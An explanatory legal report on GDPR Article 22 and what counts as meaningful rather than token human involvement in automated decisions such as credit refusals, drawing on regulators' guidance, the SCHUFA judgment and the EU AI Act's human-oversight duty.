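# Token human involvement under GDPR Article 22 and what it implies for human oversight under the EU AI Act

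## What Article 22 prohibits and why a human reviewer matters

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have serious consequences for a person, such as a refusal of credit. Organisations may make these decisions only on certain grounds and with certain safeguards. The article's scope therefore depends largely on how much a human must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

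Suppose a woman applies for a loan through a bank's online form. Software estimates the probability that she will repay, compares it with the bank's threshold and puts "refuse" on a clerk's screen. The clerk knows nothing else about her and has a long queue of similar files. He clicks "confirm", and a refusal letter goes out in his name. Formally, the clerk made the decision, but the same letter would have gone out if the software had sent it automatically. If his click counts as a human decision, Article 22 does not apply. If it doesn't, the bank has made a solely automated decision and needs a legal ground for it.

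### The text and its three conditions

In the GDPR's vocabulary the bank is the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data and answers for it. The applicant is the data subject. National regulators, the data protection authorities, enforce the rules. In plain words, the four paragraphs of Article 22 come to this:

1. A person has the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.
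2. The first paragraph does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.
3. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must protect the person by suitable measures. At the least, the person can obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.
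4. Even a decision under one of these exceptions may not rest on sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Safeguards must be in place in both cases.

Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, their performance at work or, as with the bank's software, their ability to pay.

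In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22(1) applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the term broadly, in part because recital 71 in the preamble adds that a decision "may include a measure", and held that even a credit score can qualify. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) proposed a workable test for the rule's predecessor. He wrote that making a decision about someone ordinarily means adopting a stance towards that person, and that the stance must bind its maker to some degree. An organisation cannot avoid the rule merely by labelling the result "advice".

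A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or duties. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the loan case clearly qualifies. According to Bygrave, a decision can have a significant effect even if it leaves the person's situation unchanged, as when a company runs psychometric tests on its applicants and then hires none of them. The European Commission said in 1992 that sending a brochure to a list of people selected by computer would not count, though it was commenting on a draft that covered only adverse decisions.

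If the remaining term, "solely", were read strictly, the rule would never apply, because people write the programs and so no decision is entirely a machine's. Bygrave rejected the strict reading for that reason. He took "solely" to describe a process in which nobody actively exercises real influence on the outcome. That includes a decision formally attributed to a person if nobody actively assessed the machine's result first. This is one scholar's reading of an older text, but it fits the clerk's case exactly.

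### What the exceptions cost

Safeguards apply under every exception. Article 22(3) requires them only for decisions based on a contract or consent, but the Court of Justice has held that a national law authorising automated decisions must also give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the result. The law must also require sound statistical methods and measures to limit errors and discrimination, and it cannot set aside the GDPR's general rules on lawful processing.

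The controller must also tell people that it makes decisions of this kind and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for them. Recital 71 goes further than the article. It mentions an explanation of the individual decision and states that such a measure should not concern a child.

### Involvement and intervention

A human can therefore review the case before or after the refusal. If the clerk really examines the woman's application before the bank refuses it, his examination counts as human involvement and takes the decision outside Article 22. If the bank instead relies on the contract exception and lets the software refuse her directly, an employee has to take up her case when she objects. This is human intervention, a safeguard the bank owes her because the decision falls inside the article.

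Human involvement in a decision and human intervention after it are easy to confuse, partly because Recital 71 of the GDPR uses "human intervention" for both. It applies the phrase to recruitment that runs without any human intervention and to the right to demand it afterwards. From here on, this report discusses human involvement unless it specifically mentions intervention.

### Where the rule came from

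The rule began in France. Djeffal (2020) recounts in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* that a news report revealed a government plan, SAFARI, to bring together the state's data on every citizen under a unique identifier. The scandal led to the data protection act of 1978. The government's draft covered only courts and public administration, but parliament extended it to private bodies. Under the final text, no administrative or private decision that appraised human conduct could be based solely on an automated profile, and judges could not rely on such a profile even in part for court judgments. The parliamentary report on the bill warned of a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", although the legislators had no particular French system in mind and were thinking mostly about the future.

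The European Commission took up the idea in 1990, when it proposed what became the Data Protection Directive of 1995. It gave two reasons during the drafting, both of which Bygrave quotes. One was that people would lose any influence over institutional decisions based on their "data shadow". The other, from 1992, was that a computer's output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This second reason concerns processes that already involve a human, and the tendency it describes is now called automation bias.

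The Commission discussed something close to the loan case. It explained that a lender could approve a loan on an automatic score alone, but that after a negative score the lender had to protect the applicant, for example by withholding its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Software could assist a decision, but "human judgement must have its place".

Article 15 of the Directive gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or significant effects, but only if the processing served to evaluate "certain personal aspects" such as creditworthiness or conduct. It therefore did not cover a cash machine that refused money because the account was empty. The GDPR, which replaced the Directive, dropped this condition from the wording, though Djeffal notes that some commentators would read it back in. The GDPR also added explicit consent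 to the exceptions and narrowed the exception for contracts. The Directive required only that the decision be made in the course of entering into or performing a contract, while the GDPR requires that the decision be necessary for entering into or performing it.

In 2014 the European Parliament voted for a text that barred profiling with significant effects from being based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and required it to include human assessment. The words "or predominantly" were dropped during negotiations. With them, a bank would have struggled to defend a process in which software did nearly all the work and a clerk contributed a little. Under the enacted text, the bank can try to defend that process if the clerk's contribution is real.

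### A prohibition or a right to object

For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids solely automated decisions outright or merely lets people object to them. Its wording, "The data subject shall have the right", sounds like something a person has to claim. Both versions existed under the Directive because each member state wrote its own law. According to Bygrave, Norway left it to individuals to exercise the right, while Belgium enacted a prohibition. The GDPR applies directly in every member state, so it needed a single answer.

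*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) reports that most commentators read Article 22 as a prohibition, among them Brkan, Mendoza and Bygrave, and the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities. Tosoni, and Thouvenin and colleagues, read it as a right that the individual must invoke. Article 22's opening words support the minority reading, but its structure supports a prohibition, because there would be little reason to list explicit consent as one of the exceptions if automated decisions were lawful until somebody objected.

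This mattered a great deal in practice, because if Article 22 gave people only a right to object, the bank could refuse applicants automatically and deal with the few who protested. Djeffal observes that controllers might then break the rule in the hope that people would not use their rights. Mike adds that the burden of objecting would fall on those least able to bear it, since people have to know about an automated decision before they can object to it.

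In 2023, the Court of Justice held that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle" on solely automated decisions, which can be breached even if nobody individually invokes it. The Court's reasoning was brief and relied on Article 22(2) and recital 71, which together list the only cases in which such decisions are lawful. A bank to which no exception applies therefore breaks the law the first time it automatically refuses an applicant, even if the applicant never complains.

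The 2016 text, as the Court interprets it, is the law for now, but the legislature could still change it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposed the plan, described it as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In a separate paper, EDRi (2026) objected that a new necessity test for contracts would weaken the safeguard. The member states seem to have had doubts too, since EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text dropped the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin summarises that position in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Its summary lists no change to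 Article 22 and notes that negotiations cannot begin until the Parliament has adopted its own position.

### Why a controller might want a clerk

Bygrave compared the old Article 15 to a house of cards because the whole right falls if a single condition fails. The same is true of Article 22, and the controller can avoid one condition much more easily than the others. A bank cannot make the refusal of a loan insignificant or stay in business without deciding on applications, but it can involve a clerk before the decision is sent to the applicant. If that makes the decision more than "solely" automated, the bank no longer needs an exception, and the special safeguards of Article 22 no longer apply.

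The Court's ruling probably makes token human review more tempting. A controller could wait for objections if Article 22 only gave people a right to object, but because it is a prohibition, the controller has to account for every decision. A human signature is an easy way to do that, particularly if the human works nearly as fast as the software did.

Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, published shortly before the judgment, report that commentators had called the "solely" criterion a "legal loophole". They thought it absurd that an organisation might escape the article by including a human whose part in the process made no difference. Such an organisation would still have to meet the GDPR's general duties, such as having a lawful basis for the processing. The Working Party had also already refused to accept human oversight that was "just a token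 gesture".

Token involvement, or rubber-stamping, is a human step that exists in form but has no influence on the result. It can happen even when an organisation acts in good faith. A bank that wants fewer mistakes may appoint reviewers to look at the system's output in individual cases before it takes effect, but give them so little time or information that they end up approving whatever the system produces. An organisation chart would not show the difference between these reviewers and ones who do change outcomes.

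### The AI Act

The bank in the example must also comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Among permitted systems, the Act places its strictest duties on those it classes as high-risk, which include recruitment tools and, as Mike notes, credit scoring. The company that develops the scoring software and puts it on the market is the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whether or not any particular decision is solely automated, and the bank may well hope that its clerk will satisfy both laws. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring they now start on 2 December 2027. The Council and the Parliament had both settled on that date by April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*. The EU adopted the AI part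 of the omnibus package on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

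## What the reviewer must be able to do

The clerk in the loan example has a button marked "confirm". Whether his click counts as human involvement depends largely on what else he could have done, but the GDPR does not specify what options a reviewer must have. Regulators take their test from three short paragraphs in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018).

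### The Working Party's test

The Working Party wrote that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". For example, if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated. For human involvement to count, the controller must ensure that the oversight is meaningful. The reviewer should have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, the written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing starts.

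"Actual influence" must mean that the result depended on the reviewer's assessment and would have been different if she had found a good reason to depart from the software. It can't require her to alter the result in any given case. If she read a hundred files properly and agreed with the software every time, and the software happened to be right every time, nobody would call her a rubber stamp. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) took much the same view in a letter to the country's tax administration, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), which treats human involvement as meaningful if a person's assessment, and not the computer's, determines the consequences.

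Nobody can directly observe what would have happened, though, so in practice the test depends mostly on its other parts. A reviewer who lacks the power to change the result, or the knowledge to notice that it is wrong, could not have influenced it, however good her intentions.

The Working Party also gave an example of a decision that falls outside Article 22. Software produces, in effect, a recommendation about someone, and a human "reviews and takes account of other factors in making the final decision". Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022) point out in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* that the example is broad enough to cover anything from a suggestion to interview a job applicant to a suggestion to refuse credit. It is an easy case because the human considers other factors. A clerk who has a nominal power to reject the recommendation but no other factors to consider falls between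 the Working Party's two examples.

The Working Party's guidelines are an advisory body's interpretation of the GDPR and do not bind courts. They still carry weight because the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities and replaced the Working Party in May 2018, endorsed them. A bank can expect its regulator to start from them.

Two of those regulators have turned the Working Party's few sentences into questions that an organisation can ask about its own process. The Spanish authority (AEPD) published its questions in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, after the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. The Dutch authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) put out its questions for consultation in March 2025 in a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and announced the final version that July in *Better decision-making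 with AI* (2025). The Dutch authority uses "meaningful human intervention" mainly to mean involvement before the decision, though it considers the same points relevant to a review that someone demands afterwards.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records that several consultation respondents asked about the document's legal status. According to the draft, it was a tool and should not be used as a checklist, since not every question suits every process. The final guidance keeps the draft's four headings (people, technology, process and governance), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

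### Authority

A person who has no power to depart from the software's output fails the test. The AEPD gives the example of an inmate who applies for parole. The report on him includes an algorithm's prediction of whether he will reoffend, and a judge decides. A prison officer may also be involved, but the officer can't change the prediction or the decision. He only ensures that the decision is carried out, so his involvement can't make the decision any less automated.

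More often, the reviewer is formally allowed to change the decision but can't do so in practice. In one of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' examples, a manager receives an automatic email saying that an employee is underperforming. He sees immediately that the system has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to correct it. The bank's clerk is in a similar position if he can confirm a refusal with one click but has to write to another department to reverse it, particularly when he has a queue to clear.

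Fear can stop a reviewer from changing a result, just as a missing button can. When Poland's public employment services introduced a profiling algorithm for the unemployed, staff received a handbook stating that the system recorded every change they made, including corrections to the data. A trainer who had helped to design the tool warned them against correcting profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff had the authority to change the result, but they rarely went against the algorithm. The Dutch authority takes this example from a study by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska (2022), and it is probably the best illustration of why a clause in a job description proves so little.

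The Spanish authority (AEPD) therefore treats independence as a separate question, asking whether anyone inside or outside the organisation puts pressure on the reviewer not to dispute decisions. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system may not welcome doubts about it. It may limit how many decisions a reviewer can dispute, or the reviewer may suffer for disputing one. The pressure can also be an instruction. The Dutch authority imagines an intermediary that handles insurance claims and tells both its software designers and its reviewers not to find for policyholders too often. A reviewer who follows that instruction might often disagree with the software, but only in the insurer's favour. Reviewers may also defer to the system without any pressure, so the AEPD wants continuous checks on their diligence and, in some cases, more than one reviewer.

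The controller has to check whether its reviewers do good work, but every check gives them a reason to play safe by agreeing with the software. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that reviewers should not be punished for a mistake, but adds that wrong decisions can't be free of consequences. It also acknowledges that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm, and it leaves the controller to strike the balance. At a minimum, overruling the software should not be riskier for the clerk than confirming a bad refusal, as it was in the Polish offices.

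### Competence

The word "competence" can mean legal power or skill. The AEPD uses it for the power to alter the outcome and covers training under a separate heading. The Working Party must have meant skill, since it had already mentioned authority. In its passage on the review that a person can demand after a decision, it wrote "authority and capability" instead.

The reviewer must understand the subject of the decision and, at least in outline, how the software works. If software makes a medical diagnosis, the Spanish authority expects the person who can dispute it to be a health professional from the relevant specialty. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a reviewer with no insight into how the algorithm works would essentially have to redo the whole evaluation before she could weigh its result.

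The Dutch draft describes that second kind of knowledge fairly concretely. Reviewers should know which inputs matter most, how changing them affects the output, which groups the system may flag more often and how often it is wrong. They should be able to give reasons for accepting a result as well as for rejecting it. The draft also includes the question of whether they could make the decision without the algorithm, and a good many reviewers could not. The clerk in the loan example presumably couldn't, because he has learned to operate the screen and would not know whom to lend to if the bank switched the software off.

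How demanding this is depends on the system. The Dutch authority thinks an organisation can generally arrange meaningful involvement well when the software applies fixed rules. Machine learning is harder, because a computer has worked out the link between input and output, and the people who rely on it may not be able to see why it reached a result. When no single person has both kinds of expertise, the authority suggests a team in which those who decide about people work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. That seems sensible for a hospital, but most lenders would find it expensive for ordinary loans, and it creates a risk that each half of the team assumes the other has checked.

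The Dutch authority cites an Austrian administrative court ruling that a controller must train and instruct the people who evaluate an algorithm's results so that they don't adopt those results uncritically. Experiments on whether such training works are less encouraging than the guidance.

### Information

In the loan example, the main problem is that the clerk lacks what the Working Party calls "all the relevant data". He sees only "refuse", so he cannot tell a good refusal from a bad one. Overturning some refusals at random would, on average, make the results worse. His rational choice is to agree every time, however diligent he is and however much authority he has.

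Relevant data can include information the software did not have. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a warehouse where an algorithm flags an employee as an underperformer because she clocked in later than her colleagues. A reviewer who can see her calendar knows that she was at the dentist. In other cases the human has the same data but interprets them better. An algorithm may treat an enormous sum as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address.

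The reviewer doesn't always need more information than the machine. The Dutch authority says reviewers may judge for themselves whether the algorithm's data are enough or they should look further, and that without room for this judgement the decision could still count as solely automated. The Working Party's "other factors" might suggest that reviewers always need more information, but the Dutch reading is better, because an experienced underwriter who studies the same file as the software and disagrees with its conclusion has plainly made her own decision.

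There are also good reasons to limit the information reviewers receive. The GDPR requires organisations to limit the personal data they use, with stricter limits for sensitive data. A request for more information may burden the person concerned. Many systems also draw on hundreds or thousands of data points, more than a human can take in. Too little context is just as bad, because a reviewer can't interpret a risk score of 0.5 if she doesn't know what it measures or how other people score. The AEPD asks for reviewers to have more than the individual's file. They should be able to find out how the organisation collected the data, what the model leaves out and where the system's limits are, and they need software that presents all this in a form they can analyse.

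A review before the decision can be worse for the applicant than one after it, because nobody has to ask for her views before refusing her. After an automated refusal, Article 22(3) lets her give her point of view, and the Article 29 Working Party expects the reviewer to thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything she adds. If the bank wants the clerk's earlier review to count as human involvement, it has to ensure in some other way that he can learn what the software missed.

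### Criteria

A regulator found that a reviewer also needs criteria for interpreting a system's output, although the Working Party did not mention this. In May 2021 the Portuguese data protection authority ruled on a university's use of proctoring software, which monitors students during remote exams and scores the likelihood of cheating. Professors made the final decision, but the authority held that this was not enough because they had no criteria for interpreting the scores.

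That mattered because the professors had authority and knew their subjects, but neither qualified them to interpret a high suspicion score. One professor might treat it as proof while another ignored it, and a student would have no way to challenge either decision. A reviewer who doesn't know what a score means will also find it safer to follow it than to explain why she didn't.

A person's reasons for disagreeing are often hard to put into words, while the software's result is a precise figure. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a recruiter who interviews a candidate and concludes from experience that he lacks leadership. But the algorithm has given his cover letter a 9 for leadership, and she begins to doubt herself. With criteria for the review, she would know what the 9 measures and that a poor interview is an acceptable ground for overriding it.

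Criteria can also be too rigid. If the university had told its professors to fail every student who scored above 80, the criterion would have been clear, but the professors would only have been applying the software's score without exercising any judgement. The Dutch authority suggests that controllers list the factors reviewers should consider but let them add others. So the criteria have to tell the reviewer how to assess the output without deciding the case for her.

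The Court of Justice considered a similar issue in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about the EU's directive on airline passenger records. Under the directive, national police units automatically compare passengers' data with databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A human must individually review every match. This review was clearly needed, since the Court noted that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated processing in 2018 and 2019 were false positives.

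The Court did not accept just any human look at a match. It required:

- clear and precise rules to guide the officials who do the reviewing, and to keep their practice uniform and free of discrimination;
- objective criteria by which they can check whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in such offences, and whether the automated processing was itself non-discriminatory;
- records that allow others to verify later that the processing was lawful;
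- that the authorities acting on a match take the human review into account and, where appropriate, prefer its result to the machine's.

It also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review, and observed that it might be impossible to understand why an opaque system had produced a match.

This judgment doesn't settle what counts as human involvement under the GDPR, because it concerns different legislation. The passenger directive expressly requires individual, non-automated review, and the Court was deciding how a system that screens enormous numbers of innocent travellers could be compatible with fundamental rights. Article 22 contains no such requirement, and a bank with a valid exception may make the decision without a human. The judgment is still decent evidence of what the Court thinks a review must involve when the law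 relies on one, and it reached the same conclusion about criteria as the Portuguese authority had a year earlier.

### Time

Time is the easiest element to measure, and too little of it can make all the others ineffective. In an example from the AEPD, a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, has to read and analyse 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day. She cannot do this even if she is an expert with full authority and excellent tools, and she probably has other duties too.

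Neither authority sets a minimum number of minutes. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks no ideal figure exists, since a decision with smaller consequences may need less time. It asks instead about daily targets and how many assessments each reviewer completes, and it recommends going through the process with reviewers to find out how long a decision takes. That time could be quite short for a simple file. A controller should be concerned if the schedule allows less time than a proper review takes.

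Several failures often occur together. The Dutch authority quotes Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) on workers who moderate content that an algorithm has flagged on a large social network. They usually have a few seconds for each item, are poorly paid, and few have legal or technical qualifications. Wagner concluded that they were employed partly to suggest human agency where there was very little, a problem that more time per item would not have fixed.

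Controllers may reply that they handle too many cases to review each one properly. The Article 29 Working Party accepted this argument only when discussing the exception for decisions necessary for entering into a contract. Its example was an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need solely automated decisions to sift out the irrelevant ones. A controller with too many cases to review should therefore look for an exception and provide the safeguards that go with it, rather than claim that a human reviewed them all.

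### Verified review and claimed review

The Portuguese authority asked what the professors' final say consisted of. The Spanish authority has twice reached the opposite result, accepting that human judgement kept the processing outside Article 22 in decisions on CaixaBank in January 2021 and the dating app Grindr in 2022.

An exam score comes from monitoring software that a university has bought, and the professor who receives it has no training in using it to detect fraud. A bank's staff work with financial information every day, and judging much of what happens on a dating app doesn't take specialised knowledge of statistics. So the human contribution may have been more credible in the Spanish cases. But in all three cases the organisation could point to a person who had a say, and in Portugal the inquiry went further than that.

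The outcomes in CaixaBank and Grindr don't by themselves establish that the review was real. To establish that, the AEPD would have had to find out what the staff saw, how long they took, what they were free to do and whether they ever did it. It is unclear whether it did much more than rely on the companies' descriptions of their own procedures. In 2023, by contrast, Uber failed to show an Amsterdam appeal court that its staff's reviews were more than symbolic. The questions the AEPD published after its two decisions set a stricter test than it seems to have applied in them. A statement that employees exercise their own judgement would answer only the first question, about authority, and not those about training, independence, information and time. CaixaBank and Grindr are therefore weak precedents for a controller that has only such a statement.

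Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna reviewed more than 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents issued up to April 2022. They found that in a number of disputes courts had held that Article 22 did not apply because there was some human involvement, often limited. They also found that courts and regulators were becoming more demanding, and looked at an organisation's structure, its reporting lines and whether its staff training was effective. The French authority had already taken a stricter approach under the old Directive, when it found France's university admission system in breach and ordered universities to put in place a procedure with meaningful human intervention.

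The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, did not accept the tax administration's report of human intervention as sufficient. The tax administration uses more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s, many of which pick out tax returns for extra attention. In answer to the authority's questions in March 2025, it reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools and none for nearly 15 percent. It didn't know about the rest. The authority told it to assess whether the reported human involvement was meaningful, and to find out whether the other tools involved automated decisions with significant consequences.

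In its letter, the authority summarizes its guidance in three points. First, an official who can't obtain all the relevant information, or can't take individual circumstances into account, may not be making a sufficiently meaningful assessment. Second, the official must be capable of making the decision and must understand in outline how the tool selects cases and how her assessment affects the outcome. Third, she must be able to go against the algorithm, and must do so when necessary. Time pressure or a confusing system can undermine her contribution so much that the decision still counts as solely automated.

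The same exercise suggests that few organisations keep the record that the Working Party asked for. The tax administration had carried out an impact assessment of the process in which it used the tool for fewer than 10 percent of the tools. For more than 80 percent, it had no assessment and no known plan to make one. Yet the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) had advised the government that compliance with Article 22 should be an integral part of the impact assessment.

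Adding a human doesn't remove the need for an impact assessment. The GDPR requires one for systematic and extensive evaluations of people that lead to significant decisions "based on" automated processing, without the word "solely". The Article 29 Working Party concluded that the duty covers partly automated decisions too. The bank in the example must therefore write down what its clerk does, whether or not his involvement counts under Article 22. An honest description of his job ("sees the result, clicks confirm") would largely settle whether it does.

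### Whether the test goes further than the article

Not everyone thought the Working Party was entitled to ask for all this. The Article 29 Working Party had published a first version of its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* in October 2017 and invited comments. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a think tank with corporate members, was among the respondents. Industry complained that the guidelines went beyond Article 22, but Privacy International (2017), a campaign group, expressly supported the sentence about fabricated human involvement, which remained in the final text.

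The complaint has some merit. Article 22 contains the word "solely" but doesn't mention authority, competence or relevant data. Recital 71 refers to online recruitment "without any human intervention", which could imply that any intervention is enough. Even the Working Party first defined a solely automated decision as one with no human involvement in the process, then added that the involvement had to be meaningful. The legislature also had the chance to include "predominantly" automated decisions but dropped the wording.

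The clerk's click still doesn't take the refusal outside Article 22, because the article concerns what a decision is based on, and his click adds nothing to that basis. Requiring actual influence is an interpretation of the article's own words, and Bygrave read its predecessor the same way in 2000. Dropping the word "predominantly" doesn't contradict this reading, because the Working Party's test still excludes from the article decisions to which a human made a minor but real contribution.

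Some other parts of the test, such as the requirement to consider all the relevant data, are harder to derive from the text. A loan officer might study an application and refuse it for reasons of her own, but forget to open the payslips that the applicant attached. Her decision would be careless and perhaps unlawful on other grounds, but it would be odd to call it solely automated when she made it herself. If every such lapse counted, Article 22 would become a general rule against bad decisions, which it isn't.

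The Working Party's wording allows for this distinction. The controller "must" ensure that oversight is meaningful, whereas the reviewer "should" have authority and competence and "should" consider all the relevant data. Authority is in effect indispensable, because reviewers cannot influence a result they have no power to change. The other criteria are better understood as evidence of influence. A reviewer with no training, no file and only ten seconds almost certainly had no influence, but one who falls short on a single point may have had plenty. The impact assessment has even less bearing on whether a decision is automated. If a bank forgets to record a genuine review there, the decision does not become automated, though the bank will have trouble showing that the review took place.

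## The SCHUFA judgment and scores that settle later decisions

The clerk in the loan example uses his own bank's software, but many lenders buy scores from a credit agency instead. The clerk then works for one company while the software belongs to another, and each company can blame the other for the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) dealt with this arrangement in the SCHUFA case, C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023. It ruled that a credit agency can make an automated decision merely by producing a score, if the bank then relies on it heavily enough. The Court did not rule on rubber-stamping by bank staff, although people sometimes cite the judgment as if it had.

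### The refused loan

SCHUFA sells banks and other firms scores that estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. It puts each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the others in the group have. SCHUFA does not lend money and has no contract with the people it scores.

A lender refused the claimant, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she thought were wrong. Genicot (2023) reports in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* that SCHUFA gave her score as 85.96 percent and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also pointed out that its customers made the actual decisions.

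OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority. It rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges thought that the score normally determined whether a lender would contract with an applicant and on what terms. In October 2021 they asked the CJEU whether producing a score was itself an automated decision if the company that received it "draws strongly" on it.

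This wording matters because the question already contained the most important fact. The CJEU based its answer on the Wiesbaden court's description of how German banks use scores, without investigating the practice itself.

### How a score became a decision

In paragraphs 43 to 50 of the judgment, the CJEU checked whether SCHUFA's scoring met the conditions of Article 22(1). It first read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score, then dealt with the word "solely" in a single paragraph, 47. The Court considered that condition met because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling and the Wiesbaden court's question described the score as automatically produced.

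The Court first discussed the bank's role in paragraph 48, where it considered whether the score significantly affected the applicant. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The Court held that such a score affects the applicant at least significantly. In paragraph 50 it concluded that if a score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22(1).

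German was the language of the case, and the German text uses the same word, *maßgeblich*, for both "draws strongly" and "determining role", which English readers could take for two different thresholds. *Maßgeblich* is closer to "decisive" than to "strong", so the threshold is probably somewhat higher than the English version suggests.

The Court supported this reading by arguing that if the score were only a preparatory act and only the bank's act counted as a decision, the agency would escape Article 22 even though its automated processing had largely settled the outcome. In paragraph 61 the Court called this a risk of circumvention and a "lacuna in legal protection". It reasoned in paragraph 63 that the applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from the agency, because the agency would have made no automated decision. She might have a right to one from the bank if the bank's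 refusal was solely automated, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. OQ had run into this problem.

I think the information argument is the stronger of the two because it holds even if everyone acts in good faith. A bank could have excellent reviewers and still be unable to tell an applicant why her score was low.

If the score is a decision, Article 22 prohibits the agency from producing it unless an exception applies. The agency must also offer the safeguards, which are awkward to apply here because a SCHUFA employee can review and correct a score at the applicant's request, but only the bank can grant the loan.

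### What the Court left undecided

The CJEU placed the decision inside SCHUFA, where the score was calculated automatically. It therefore didn't need to ask whether bank employees had the authority, time or information to depart from the score, or whether anyone at the bank looked at the applications. As a result, the judgment contains no test for whether a human reviewer is merely nominal. A bank employee who reads the file afterwards can't have taken part in producing the score. Her work matters only because it may show that the bank doesn't rely heavily on the score.

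Paragraph 47 is also a poor basis for a general rule about "solely". The GDPR's definition of profiling doesn't exclude human contributions. If all profiling counted as solely automated, the word "solely" would be redundant in most of the cases that Article 22 was written for. The reasoning was harmless in SCHUFA's case, since nobody claimed that its employees worked out scores by hand.

Genicot also thinks the Court seems to have swapped its grounds for two conditions. It used the credit context to show that there was a decision, and the bank's reliance on the score to show that there was a significant effect. He would have expected the bank's reliance to show that the score was a decision. The result is the same either way, but the difference matters when citing the judgment on human involvement, because the Court discussed the bank's conduct under "significant effect" and not under "solely".

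Paragraph 54 mentions the right to obtain human intervention, and paragraph 66 repeats it for national laws that authorise automated decisions. These passages concern review after a permitted automated decision and don't describe what a reviewer must do beforehand to keep a decision outside Article 22.

The Advocate General, whose public opinions advise the Court but do not bind it, had reached the same answer on 16 March 2023. The Court's press release, CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-634/21* (2023), led with his view that scoring is profiling. Mondaq's *The Advocate General on profiling in the financial sector* summarises his full conclusion, that this profiling itself has legal or similar effects on a person if the lender draws strongly on the score. In his view, much as in the Court's later judgment, the bank's reliance turns the agency's score into a decision. The Court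 cited his Opinion on the prohibition, profiling, the breadth of "decision" and the information gap, but none of the passages citing it sets a standard for the bank's own staff.

### Two banks and one cut-off

Suppose two banks buy scores from the same agency. At each bank, 1,000 applicants score below the same cut-off. Bank A refuses 970 of them. Bank B checks their income and collateral and refuses 600.

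Bank A's figures resemble the facts before the CJEU. If the low scores are the reason for the refusals, the agency makes a decision when it scores bank A's applicants. It then needs an exception and owes those applicants an explanation. Bank B lent to 400 people with low scores after looking at their circumstances. The score probably doesn't play a determining role there, so producing it probably isn't a decision.

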